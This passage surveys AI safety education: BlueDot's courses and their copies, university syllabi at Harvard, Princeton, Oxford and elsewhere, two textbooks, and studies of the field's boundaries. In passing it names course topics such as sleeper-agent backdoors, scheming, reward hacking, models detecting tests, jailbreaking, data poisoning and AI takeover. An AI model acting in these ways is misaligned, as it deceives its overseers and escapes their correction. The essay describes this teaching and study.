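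These numbers are hard to compare with earlier ones. In 2025 BlueDot Impact counted about 5,000 people trained and around 1,000 graduates in high-impact jobs. In a July 2026 description, it still cited over 5,000 people and $35 million. Either growth was very fast that year or the July page was out of date. The number in relevant jobs seems to have fallen from about 1,000 to "100s" while the total doubled, but the 2025 figure also covered policy and biosecurity, so BlueDot may have been counting different people.

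It is also unclear how much of a course somebody has to take to count as trained. In the March 2024 round, about a quarter of participants did not attend the last taught session. Counting everyone who enrolled would therefore give a noticeably larger total than counting only those who completed the course.

BlueDot co-founder Dewi Erwan said in an October 2026 interview on its blog that roughly two to three thousand people work full time on making AI go well. By that estimate, BlueDot had trained three to five times as many people as the field employs. Most of them can't be working in it full time, as one would expect of an introductory course.

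BlueDot may still be the main entry point to the field, as it claims. If 600 of its graduates work in a field of 2,500, they make up almost a quarter of it, and plausibly no other programme has a larger share. But some of them already worked on AI safety when they applied, and others would have found a way in without the course. Many applicants had also heard about AI safety before they found BlueDot, from a student group, a friend or a book.

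### Copies by student groups

BlueDot's syllabus also reaches people through courses run by other groups. Landes wrote in *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)* that using it is "largely permissionless". Groups may adapt the reading lists, exercises, sample answers and discussion documents if they credit BlueDot and make clear that they are running the course themselves. BlueDot also asks them to report how many people finished and whether any stood out. A group in Christchurch, New Zealand, used the materials for an eight-week course with about nine people a week.

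In autumn 2025 the Toronto group TAISI described its readings as "(almost) a copy" of BlueDot's alignment curriculum. TAISI's eight-week program included the session on robustness, unlearning and control that Jones had added to BlueDot's course in June 2024. BlueDot was already replacing that course because it no longer thought it adequate. The older course's second unit, archived as BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2*, still included Nate Soares's "Four background claims", a core reading since 2021. The first unit of the 2026 course doesn't include the essay, but students in Toronto probably still read it.

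Parts of an older version of the course remained in use elsewhere. The opening of *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025), another fellowship's syllabus, closely follows the wording of Ngo's 2022 document, including its optional week 0 on machine learning. BlueDot Impact had removed that week in June 2024 because people kept confusing it with the introductory meeting. A text or session that BlueDot drops may therefore stay in other groups' courses for a year or more, and some groups may never drop it.

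MIT's student group, MAIA, made more of its own choices. Its *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) has eight weeks and still assigns no work outside the meetings. The spring syllabus gives a week each to outer and inner alignment, older terms that don't appear in the unit titles of BlueDot's current course. It also has a week on law and governance, including liability and American export controls on China. It has no week on agent foundations either, though the group was free to restore the subject.

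MAIA revises its course quickly. Between spring and summer 2026, it kept the order of the weeks but replaced alignment audits, in the week on interpretability and evaluations, with newer topics such as whether models can tell that someone is testing them. In the week on control and scalable oversight, MAIA tells newcomers to read BlueDot's article on scalable oversight, which it lists ahead of research papers by Redwood. BlueDot wrote the article because it thought there was no good alternative. The recommended readings include Christiano's 2016 post on humans consulting copies of themselves, an early form of the idea behind iterated amplification.

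Lens Academy instead built its introductory programme on AI risk around a single book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares. The first unit of BlueDot's technical course includes no readings by either of them.

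## University courses and textbooks since 2022

A university course on alignment can attract students who just need an elective, while most people who join a BlueDot course or a student group's reading course are already interested in AI safety. Such university courses were rare until recently. When Roger Grosse taught alignment at the University of Toronto in early 2024, he thought it was only the fifth time a major university had offered a regular course on the subject. All but one of the others had started in the previous six months.

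Grosse explained his choice of readings in *About This Course*. The field had developed mostly outside universities, and many of its basic ideas were scattered across the internet in forms that newcomers couldn't easily absorb or judge, so he used papers like those at the NeurIPS conference wherever possible. Students presented and discussed these papers, and he lectured on topics nobody had yet written up for AI researchers. About half the course dealt with idealised models of powerful AI, such as optimal planners. At about the same time, BlueDot was dropping agent foundations, its closest equivalent to this material.

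### Lessons from other people's accidents

Dan Hendrycks recorded the lectures for Intro to ML Safety, an eight-week online course from the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit he directs. The second week covers safety engineering, the study of how accidents happen in complex systems and how to prevent them. The course then turns to robustness, although the compilers of the TAI safety database had thought Hendrycks's own robustness papers "very borderline". Monitoring and control follow, and then a week on "systemic safety", which includes using machine learning to forecast events and defend computer networks. The main discussion of existential risk comes in the last week, whereas Ngo made the case for risk in the first three weeks of his course.

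A version of the course from 2023 or later has eight required texts outside week 2, and Hendrycks wrote or co-wrote four of them. In week 2, participants can read either a conference paper on fooling reading-comprehension systems or Steinhardt's "More Is Different for AI" together with a long post by Ajeya Cotra, which argues that the easiest path to transformative AI probably leads to an AI takeover. Participants who distrust speculation, as many of Gates and Burns's 28 readers did, can therefore finish the course without reading Cotra.

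The optional texts for that week include several by Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, and her colleagues, one of which proposes an alternative to Perrow's theory of normal accidents. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a chapter that introduces "the system safety canon" to people working on AI, also focuses on Leveson's work. In this tradition, safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around a machine, so inspecting the machine alone cannot establish it. The chapter argues that AI researchers and policymakers had not yet learned this, though some, including Hendrycks, had.

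Hendrycks wrote the nearly 500-page textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025) to replace the "largely implicit conceptual models" that people bring to AI risk with "explicit, time-tested models" from engineering, economics, biology and other fields. Alignment takes up about 19 pages, in one section of one chapter. Safety engineering gets about 60 pages, and collective action problems, including game theory, get more than 80.

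The safety engineering chapter begins with ways of measuring risk, such as counting "nines" of reliability. A system that works 99 per cent of the time has two nines, and one that works 99.9 per cent of the time has three and fails a tenth as often. Hendrycks then covers models that trace an accident to failed components. In the Swiss cheese model, each safeguard is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. After a section on the limits of such models, he turns to systemic ones like Leveson's, in which an accident can happen even when every part works as designed.

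These ideas will probably date more slowly than papers about particular AI models. But engineers tested them mostly on systems whose parts, such as valves, could fail but had no aims of their own and didn't look for ways around the safeguards. Calling the ideas "time-tested" therefore overstates how well they have been tested for AI.

This book has a chapter each on game theory, complex systems and governance, which reading lists neglected according to the blogger's April 2026 complaint. It also has about 11 pages on fairness and bias, but Hendrycks leaves out many other present harms, such as misinformation and privacy breaches, because other authors already cover them well.

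### A textbook closer to the old syllabus

CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety in Paris, teaches what it describes as the first accredited AI safety courses in France, at the École normale supérieure and in the MVA master's programme. Its staff turned the course material into a free online textbook. *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) stays much closer than Hendrycks does to the courses that people in AI safety had already built. It has chapters on capabilities, risks, strategies, governance and evaluations, followed by four on topics that Ngo's course also covered: specification, generalisation, scalable oversight and interpretability. The chapter on scalable oversight includes iterated amplification and debate. The textbook has no chapter on agent foundations, and BlueDot's current course has no unit on it either.

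In its funding appeal on Manifund, a site where projects ask for money, the project criticized existing courses for relying on a "patchwork" of links to posts and papers that varied in technical depth and style. In a second appeal, Manifund's *AI Safety Textbook*, it argued that its book and the Center for AI Safety's met different needs, and that readers of its own book should be able to start contributing to research or engineering. The main author, Markov Grey, had previously written explanations for Stampy, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Atlas*.

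CeSIA reports in *Impact* that the book has directly reached more than 1,000 students and draws on over 650 academic sources. It also projects 7,300 independent readers a year.

### What a book changes

The first problem a textbook solves is inconsistent vocabulary. Hendrycks, for example, discusses reward hacking as "proxy gaming", while the *Atlas* treats it as a form of "specification gaming". Ngo's 2022 syllabus put it under "reward misspecification", and older texts treat it as a failure of outer alignment. Someone reading these texts through separate links has to work out that they discuss much the same thing. A textbook reader learns one set of terms, though she may still meet others in papers.

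A textbook author can also write whatever is missing, whereas Ngo often had to use the nearest existing text. The disadvantage is that readers get everyone's views in one person's words. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the second author of the *Atlas*, also wrote "Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability", a critique that BlueDot lists as optional reading. The *Atlas*'s summary of its own interpretability chapter is much milder, describing the techniques as having "significant limitations" but also as some of the best attempts at understanding these systems.

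Books are slower to revise than online reading lists. Ngo replaced a reading after one person objected in a comment. The Library of Congress had catalogued Hendrycks's book, the Center for AI Safety's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, by the end of September 2024, nearly three months before OpenAI announced o3, the model that prompted BlueDot to redesign its courses. The book's website now points readers to an "abridged and updated" version, a free course on Coursera. The *Atlas* is online and open source, so its authors can change it at any time, but rewriting a chapter still takes longer than replacing a link. One benefit of slow revision is that students who take a course two years apart can assume they have read the same thing.

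Instructors who use a textbook still have to choose what to assign. At two minutes a page, Hendrycks's book would take about 16 hours to read, more than all the preparation for a 14-hour course.

Kuhn expected textbooks to appear after a field had settled on one view. These two textbooks came out within about a year of each other and divide the subject quite differently, as they might if two schools of thought had each written their own.

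### Menus and experiments

Princeton's *COS 598A* (2025), taught by Peter Henderson, has a very long reading list from which students choose. Each week two panels debate a paper or two. One student presents, two defend the work and two attack it, and the audience scores the paper before and after the debate. The week on alignment had 18 suggested texts. The readings are closer to a list than a syllabus, since most students could skip most of them.

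Henderson's course also covers much that BlueDot's does not. Students could debate a case study of software that helps screen child-abuse reports, control-theory methods for keeping robots safe, or Lina Khan's law review article on Amazon and competition. The interpretability week seems to draw heavily on Neel Nanda's 2024 list, so its 32 texts are probably not 32 independent recommendations. The two lists have similar headings, and each has eight entries on sparse autoencoders and related methods.

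Boaz Barak started Harvard's *CS 2881R* in September 2025. He had asked for ideas in a LessWrong post, *Call for suggestions*, and earlier courses at Princeton, Toronto and Stanford came up in the discussion. In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, Barak chose measurement and scale as the course's two themes. He wanted students to ask whether each danger and each safety method would get better or worse as AI systems grew.

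Barak's students had to reproduce research as well as read it. To apply, they reproduced a variant of a result on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave much more widely. The original paper was only a few months old. According to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, by the head teaching assistant, 274 people filled in the interest form and fewer than 70 got in. Those students later reproduced one of five suggested papers with a small variation. The teaching assistant thought universities could be especially useful for this kind of work, because many safety papers amount to "we tried a thing and it worked", and someone needs to find out when it stops working.

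The staff enforced the reading only lightly. In Harvard's student evaluation (2025), 34 students rated the course materials 4.41 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.13 for the department. One student asked for excerpts because people start skimming when they have more than 150 pages.

The counts below cover the required texts from Intro to ML Safety (every week except week 2) and from Princeton's alignment week, plus the nine texts marked as pre-reading on Harvard's schedule. Those nine are for the lectures on model training and recursive self-improvement. A text counts as peer-reviewed if a journal or main conference had accepted it by the time of the class.

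| Readings | Peer-reviewed | Other company papers and posts | Forum posts | Other preprints, reports and talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intro to ML Safety (8) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Princeton, alignment week (18) | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Harvard, pre-reading (9) | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Forum posts have almost disappeared from the reading lists. Intro to ML Safety includes only one forum item, a long one that participants read in parts over four weeks. Peer-reviewed papers have only partly replaced the posts. All five of Harvard's pre-readings on training came from AI companies, including OpenAI's paper on following instructions, Anthropic's on Constitutional AI and the Chinese company DeepSeek's on its R1 model.

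### "As gospel"

One Harvard student wrote in the evaluation that the course's main problem was that it "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel". The student wanted far more discussion, and suspected that putting nearly every session on YouTube kept it from becoming controversial. Another student considered the focus on industry work a strength because it taught them how the industry thinks about safety.

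The schedule partly supports the first student. It lists ten guest lecturers, eight of whom worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The other two came from Redwood Research and Apollo Research, and none is listed with a university. Barak works part-time at OpenAI. He acknowledged the possible conflict of interest on the course page and again in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025), where he said he could get speakers from OpenAI more easily and knew its methods better. When a commenter was surprised by this, Barak named seven confirmed speakers from elsewhere.

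Some reliance on companies is hard to avoid in a course about the most advanced models, because the companies train them and publish most of what is known about their training. But that explains the readings on training better than it explains the shortage of critics. The head teaching assistant also reported that students had a fairly strong desire for more time to question guests and dispute contested claims.

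The course had some ties to the existing AI safety community. In *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, Jay, Natalia and Atticus explained why they had enrolled. Jay helped run Harvard's AI safety student group and hoped to learn about threats they might have overlooked. Students posted 11 pieces on LessWrong. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which had also paid for the *Atlas*, offered to help other universities with the costs of running the seminar.

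By October 2026 Barak was teaching the course again. His posted notes (Barak 2026) show that he had added a lecture on cyber capabilities to the second week and moved recursive self-improvement from the sixth lecture to the fourth. The guests now included the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

### Oxford and the courses of 2026

Fazl Barez taught Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* over five days in October 2025. The course page lists topics, practical sessions and speakers rather than readings. Monday covered outer and inner alignment, deception and scheming. Wednesday included a case study on "sleeper agents", presumably the 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave models hidden bad behaviour that survived safety training. Ngo had removed Hubinger's texts from the core of his own course in 2022, but Barez's course still began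 with Hubinger's terms three years later. Any Oxford student could attend the lectures. Students on one doctoral programme also did the practical work and wrote 1,500 words on one way alignment can fail.

Universities teach two subjects that BlueDot dropped. Scott Niekum's UMass course, *CS 690S* (2026), spends three of its 24 teaching sessions on inverse reinforcement learning (inferring goals from behaviour) and one on AI risks in general. Niekum presents alignment as a history of researchers' attempts to specify what a machine should do, without adopting a particular definition of the term. His students submit a written critique of each reading, usually two per class, so the reading is much harder to skip than at Harvard.

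The Fields Institute's *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course* (2026), on mathematics for AI safety, spends a week on agency and decision theory. Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, covers models of goal-directed behaviour, power-seeking and corrigibility, which is an AI's willingness to let people correct it. Part of agent foundations is therefore now taught in a mathematics course. Liokumovich also suggests Hendrycks's textbook and lecture notes from Grosse, Barak and Lionel Levine of Cornell, so university teachers have begun to recommend one another's courses.

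In other courses, alignment is only a small part of a broader subject. A generative AI course at the University of California, San Diego lists existential threats as one topic alongside jailbreaking, deepfakes and data poisoning, and devotes a whole part to watermarking. Much of this variety probably comes from the instructors' specialities. Guillory's description of a teacher who starts with the books she wants to teach fits these courses better than a later BlueDot syllabus.

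### One text in common

The next table compares three reading lists: the required and optional texts of Intro to ML Safety, Princeton's suggested readings up to its April week on regulation, and the readings for the three Harvard lectures that have any on the schedule. It includes some of the texts that appear on more than one list and a few of the many that appear on only one.

| Text | Intro to ML Safety | Princeton | Harvard |
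|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco on goals that generalise badly | Optional | Suggested | Further resource |
| Ouyang on following instructions (OpenAI) | – | Suggested | Pre-reading |
| Bai on Constitutional AI (Anthropic) | – | Suggested | Pre-reading |
| Christiano on learning from human preferences (2017) | – | Suggested | Further resource |
| *Toy Models of Superposition* (Anthropic) | Required | Suggested | – |
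| *TruthfulQA*, a test of whether models repeat human falsehoods | Optional | – | Further resource |
| *Risks from Learned Optimization* | – | Suggested | – |
| Leveson on accidents | Optional | – | – |
| Khan on Amazon | – | Suggested | – |
| Carlsmith's report on scheming | – | – | Further resource |
| DeepSeek's R1 paper | – | – | Pre-reading |

Only Langosco's paper is on all three lists. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who studies how machines can learn what people want, is also on all three, but with different papers. None of the lists includes Yudkowsky, Soares or Ngo, and Bostrom appears only through an optional talk in Intro to ML Safety. The papers by Langosco and Ouyang were core readings in Ngo's 2022 community course. Both report experiments on trained models, which probably made it easier for university courses to adopt them.

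Three lists are a very small sample, and some are less complete than others. A dash in the Harvard column means little because ten of the 13 lectures are missing, including the one on interpretability, where *Toy Models* would fit best. Princeton's list is so long that being on it is only a weak sign of a work's standing. Yudkowsky's absence is somewhat better evidence, because even the optional readings don't include him.

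### A survey and a course in Japan

*Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) compared nine courses and programmes, six of them outside Japan. It found that the university courses sampled abroad commonly began with some machine learning, moved on to safety concepts such as robustness and alignment, and then had students practise testing systems and analysing failures. Japanese courses focused more on ethics and general knowledge of AI and included less technical practice.

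They describe the survey as illustrative. They write that all six courses abroad include at least partial technical practice, but their table marks two of them, at Princeton and MIT, as "Limited". They also describe coding projects at Princeton in which students replicate or extend safety papers. The contrast with Japan may well be real, but it depends on judgements like these about a handful of course descriptions.

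Tan and colleagues designed a seven-week course to fill the gap at a science and engineering university in Japan. Thirty-five students enrolled in 2024. They met for three and a half hours a week, learned the basics of machine learning before alignment, and wrote no code. They also worked in groups on plans for testing and reducing a particular risk. One of the invited talks covered agent foundations and corrigibility, a subject that BlueDot had cut that year.

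Nineteen students answered the end-of-course survey. Sixteen were satisfied with the course, and 16 felt they had at least somewhat achieved its aims in ethics and safety reasoning. Two said they had not achieved them at all. Tan and colleagues suggest that weak backgrounds in machine learning, the compressed timetable and the lack of coding may explain the low scores, but two responses are too few to confirm this. They acknowledge that satisfied students may have been more likely to reply, and that they did not test students' knowledge before or after the course. Several students asked for coding or more technical content, and Tan and colleagues plan to add short demonstrations by the instructor. One of the seven groups turned its project into a peer-reviewed workshop paper at the ICLR conference in 2025.

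## Studies of who is inside the field and who is left out

People who compile reading lists and teach courses can explain what they chose, but they will have trouble noticing what they all leave out. Since 2024, several researchers, some of them critics of the field, have studied its boundaries by asking who works with whom and which harms of AI the field's members treat as part of their work.

### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

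Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang published "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They did the work at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, interviewed Ahmed about how the study began. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to AI safety through his FTX Future Fund. Ahmed had met people from this community as a graduate student at Berkeley and thought of them as close-knit but marginal, and she wanted to see what so much money would do. Some of it went to computer science professors, who used it to take a semester off teaching and didn't ask what ideas lay behind the grant. FTX went bankrupt that November, but the community kept growing.

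Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examined four places where its members produce and spread ideas:

- Online community-building, which includes web forums and career advice such as that of 80,000 Hours.
- Forecasting of how AI will develop.
- Research papers on AI safety.
- Competitions that offer prizes for work on questions the community cares about.

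In their account, these activities reinforce one another, and all draw on ideas from effective altruism, longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions) and the study of existential risk. Members then take jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, and bring the ideas with them.

The paper opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, discovers the forums and takes a job building language models. The student eventually realises that one community has shaped most of these decisions. Ahmed and colleagues say this approximates a real path, and it probably does. But the student reads the book, makes friends in the group and forms a career plan at about the same time, so the example can't show what would have happened without the book.

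In an interview on *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed called *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's books the "canon" of the growing community. That list fits an effective altruism group better than an alignment course. The core of Ngo's 2021 syllabus had one chapter of *Superintelligence* and nothing by Ord or MacAskill, and its largest source was OpenAI.

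The claim that the community has one set of ideas is also too simple, partly on Ahmed's own evidence. She told Overthink that most of her interviewees were very earnest, and that not all of them were effective altruists or longtermists. Many seemed to want a place to discuss these subjects without being stigmatised. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports that the 17 experts interviewed were more divided than an outsider might expect. The interviewer had asked them to answer from their own view of the world and not defer to others, which may have brought out more disagreement than they show at work. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compared effective altruists' work on AI safety with their work on tropical diseases and cultured meat, and described the movement's ambitions to direct research as "various and contested".

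Ahmed and colleagues have a stronger argument if the shared ideas are premises. Christiano and Yudkowsky, for example, disagree about almost every plan for alignment, but both think that very capable AI could be catastrophic and that the problem is worth working on now. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats the risk of monoculture as the study's main lesson. It says the community's reliance on trust and reputation makes that risk worse, and proposes requiring researchers to publish enough of their material for outsiders to check it.

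The study was reviewed in an unusual way. Jenna Burrell, who edited the special issue with Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that the contributors reviewed one another's work, and that she had collected papers about power in AI that were struggling to find a publisher. Metcalf said earlier reviewers had often found such papers too negative or too general about people, and he saw this as pressure not to criticise the community. He may be right, but a reviewer could also in good faith call a paper too general if it treats several overlapping movements as one, and fellow contributors to an issue on the same theme were less likely to do so.

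Someone posted the study's abstract and introduction on LessWrong. One reader found the text hard to get through and couldn't identify its main point. The poster explained that they weren't an author, and another comment was about formatting. Nobody in the thread discussed whether the argument was true. An insular community would probably respond this way, but so would any forum where someone posts a long abstract without saying why it matters.

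### Who writes with whom

Ahmed and colleagues left the AI ethics community out of their analysis, noting only that people often present it as the opposite of AI safety. Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the distance between the two in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They presented the work at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). Their data came from 12 other conferences on machine learning, language processing, AI ethics and security.

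The researchers started with 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025 and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model then checked the matches, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Papers that matched only safety keywords were classed as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the remaining 9.5 per cent, which matched both, as mixed. The researchers labelled each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers. To build the network of authors, they kept the 4,564 people with at least two papers and linked those who had written a paper together.

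Their main measure is homophily, the share of links that join two people from the same group. Suppose a network has ten links, of which five join two safety researchers, three join two ethics researchers, and two join one of each. Eight of the ten links stay within a group, so homophily is 80 per cent. It is lower for each group taken separately, because a link between the groups counts against both. Seven links involve a safety researcher, and five of those join two safety researchers (71 per cent). Five links involve an ethics researcher, and three of those join two ethics researchers (60 per cent).

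Homophily in the real network was 83.1 per cent overall, 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics. Overall homophily would be about 50 per cent if the two groups were equal in size and people chose co-authors without regard to field.

Some of the separation comes from the method, because Roytburg and Miller labelled people by the words in their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper. Two people who wrote all their papers together would always get the same label, even if one had trained in fairness research and the other in AI control. To check that the result wasn't due to chance, Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels among the authors at random. Shuffling also removes the built-in similarity between co-authors, so the test can't show how much of the 83.1 per cent comes from that similarity.

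Mixed authors, who made up 51 per cent of the people in the network, are another difficulty. By these definitions, a purely safety author can't have written with a purely ethics author, because their joint paper would have contained keywords from at least one field and made one of them mixed. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have counted at least some mixed authors as safety or ethics, so their statement that over four in five collaborations are between people exclusively focused on one field can't be quite right.

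They also argue that a few well-connected people hold the two sides together. The comparison with shuffled labels gives this less support than their wording suggests:

| Measure | Observed | Labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths between the sides that run through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| The same for the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

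Most of the concentration would appear even if the labels were meaningless, because a few prolific authors connect everybody in a network like this. The last row is better evidence of a gap, though the gap is moderate. When Roytburg and Miller linked papers that shared an author, instead of people who shared a paper, overall homophily fell to 71.2 per cent. Only 46.5 per cent of the links involving a safety paper led to another safety paper, so many people who write about safety also write about ethics.

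Co-authorship is a poor measure of what researchers read. A safety researcher may know the fairness literature well without ever writing a paper with anyone who contributes to it. The data also exclude preprints and forum posts, where much of the alignment canon first appeared.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the contents of the AI ethics and AI safety literatures. They took 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. No peer-reviewed conference is devoted to AI safety alone, so they assembled 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review, 35 organisations and some individual researchers. One of the two authors then read the titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three risk categories.

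Only ethics researchers paid much attention to algorithmic management at work, data collection without consent, or people's lack of recourse against automated decisions. Only safety researchers wrote much about attackers who tamper with a model's reward signal, or about models that improve themselves. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found seven areas of overlap, including unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and the difficulty of explaining what a model does. They also found that the two sets of abstracts had grown more alike over the years, with safety moving towards ethics more than the reverse. They caution that some of the recent similarity may come from AI writing tools, which make everyone's prose more alike.

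### A map drawn from the canon

In 2026 a group of social science PhD students posted a different map of co-authorship on LessWrong and asked readers to check it. It covered 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. More than 95 per cent of the authors were in a single connected network. Less than a tenth had listed different kinds of employer on different papers, often because they had moved between universities and companies mid-career, but this group made up over 60 per cent of the people who most often lay on the shortest path between others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each produced many papers but ranked well below leading universities for connections to well-connected institutions.

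The students called AI safety a "trading zone", where organisations exchange knowledge, money and computing power but stay independent. Their account of a well-connected field is compatible with Roytburg and Miller's account of a divided one, because the students mapped connections within AI safety, while Roytburg and Miller described the divide between AI safety and AI ethics.

The students chose the 200 papers by hand to represent what people in the field regard as canon. They began with landmark papers, added others from forums, social media and searches, and compared the result with four existing selections: LessWrong's yearly "best of" posts on AI safety, CHAI's recommended materials, Barak's Harvard syllabus and the references in Hendrycks's textbook. One commenter objected that this way of selecting papers affected the conclusions, and said the students should state it more openly.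 The commenter noted that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* alone had about 5,000 citing papers, most of which would never appear on such lists.

Another commenter suggested adding the papers from training programmes such as MATS, which would bring in several hundred more. Many of these programmes take supervisors from universities and companies, and their fellows may list a graduate school as their affiliation. Work done at a non-profit could then look like university work, which might partly explain why universities are prominent on the map.

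The students replied that every hand-picked sample reflects the opinions of whoever picks it. They had worried that keywords would distort the result in such a fragmented subject, a reasonable concern given how keywords affected Roytburg and Miller's labels. They also planned to compare their map with a larger and less selective set of papers. Until they do, the map is best read as showing who wrote the canon. It isn't independent evidence that the reading lists chose the right people, because the students used some of those lists to check their sample.

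### Twenty-one years of research directions

A July 2026 history of AI safety, also on LessWrong, lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, such as grants, publications and the founding of organisations, and sorts them into 18 research directions. Foundations and strategy, which includes agent foundations, fell from 67 per cent of events in 2005–2013 (six of only nine) to 6 per cent in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60 per cent. The compiler warned that recent years were researched much more thoroughly, and that the totals reflect how much material they had collected rather than the amount of activity in the field.

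Preprint counts give a second measure. Papers on learning from human feedback rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. By then it was a standard technique, and most people who used it were probably not thinking about safety. Papers on mechanistic interpretability rose from about 69 to 657. Agent foundations had few events after 2021, and the only one in 2024 was MIRI's move from research to communications and policy, but researchers kept publishing preprints on agent foundations. The compiler concluded that research directions rarely die, and that more often another field absorbs them or they continue with less attention.

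Events in agent foundations, such as grants and papers, had already become less frequent before BlueDot made the subject optional in its course in early 2023 and removed it by March 2024. This order suggests that the course followed researchers and donors, who had already turned to large models. But there are so few events that one missing grant or paper could change the apparent date of the decline.

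The compiler found about $764 million in itemised grants, of which $326 million went to field-building, more than to any other direction. This supports Ahmed and colleagues' view that the community puts a great deal into recruiting and training people. But the field-building category includes large government programmes, and according to the history, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Their study, which began with one billionaire's fund, may therefore describe the field in 2022 better than in 2026.

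None of these studies isolates the effect of reading lists. Two people may write together because they read the same texts, or because they share a supervisor or an office. A history of events can show only that one change came before another. Measuring the effect would require giving similar groups of newcomers different readings and checking a few years later what they worked on and whom they cited. Gates and Burns came closest to an experiment on readings, but they gave all their participants the same texts and didn't follow up with them.

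### Which harms count as safety

Reading lists also depend on what people think the subject is. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) begin *What Is AI Safety?* with a definition that most researchers would probably accept, which they call the Safety Conception. Under this definition, a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. That covers research on algorithmic bias, invasions of privacy, misinformation and the concentration of power as clearly as research on an AI that deceives its developers.

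They argue that people in the field often use a narrower definition in practice. They distinguish a manifest concept, which people believe they are applying, from an operative concept, which determines how people classify particular cases. Someone might say that AI safety is about preventing harm, but then say that a study of biased hiring software isn't really safety research. Shah's note that DeepMind's paper on social harms didn't cover alignment risks is a similar case.

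*What Is AI Safety?* traces the field's working concept of AI safety to two main sources. One is the habit of defining the field by catastrophic risks from future systems. The other is the idea, presented in Hendrycks's textbook, that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. Engineers usually ask how to prevent a given harm. The paper points out that this approach assumes the outcome is harmful and that one can measure whether it has occurred, so research that questions either assumption tends to fall outside the field.

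Harding and Kirk-Giannini then argue that the broad concept would be the best one to have, because it would let people judge each project by how much harm it might prevent, without first sorting projects into two camps. They think the boundary affects what researchers are expected to read, whom they work with, and which experts governments consult.

This is a good argument against telling a government that bias belongs to another field. It is weaker when applied to a course on alignment, which covers only part of AI safety even on the narrow definition. If AI safety included every harm from AI, it would still need specialists. Course organisers would have more material to choose from, but they would still have 14 hours, and the broader definition wouldn't help them decide what to include.

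Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, doubts that "AI safety" needs a single meaning. He calls it a boundary object, something that different groups can discuss and cooperate on without agreeing what it is. One example is the 2023 American executive order on AI, which dealt with civil rights, lost jobs and biological weapons together. This looseness is useful in politics but less so to a newcomer, who may take a course called AI safety without realising that other people use the name for a different subject.

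### A fair division of labour, or a blind spot

The simplest defence of leaving AI ethics off an introductory alignment list is that people can learn it elsewhere. It has its own courses, textbooks and conferences, and the conferences had produced nearly 1,800 papers by mid-2025. One hurried week on AI ethics would take two hours from material that beginners can't easily find in another course, and would probably cover the subject poorly. BlueDot's single optional week on agent foundations had much the same problem.

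Some people also thought that ethics needed the help less. Ahmed told Overthink that 80,000 Hours judged causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness, and that people argued early on that everybody worked on ethics and nobody on existential risk. She thinks AI safety has since received so much money that it is no longer neglected. The argument was stronger in 2016 than it is now, but even then it only concerned where one more researcher would do the most good. Someone who chooses alignment for that reason may still need to know what ethics researchers have found.

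Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this arrangement "compartmentalized coexistence", in which one group handles fairness and the other handles alignment. They grant that it keeps both groups visible. But problems that involve both fairness and alignment may be neglected, and each group may rediscover what the other already knows. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports a similar complaint from natural language processing researchers that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability often reinvent existing methods. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the field, so the article isn't entirely an outsider's criticism.

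Some ethics cases are also alignment problems by the field's own definition. Ahmed's example is software that screens job applicants and was trained on CVs mostly from white men at elite universities. If the employer wanted the best candidates but the software learned to favor people who resembled past employees, it is selecting for something the employer didn't intend, because the training data were a poor stand-in for what the employer wanted. A course's week on specification could use this example as easily as a boat-racing program that collects points without finishing the race.

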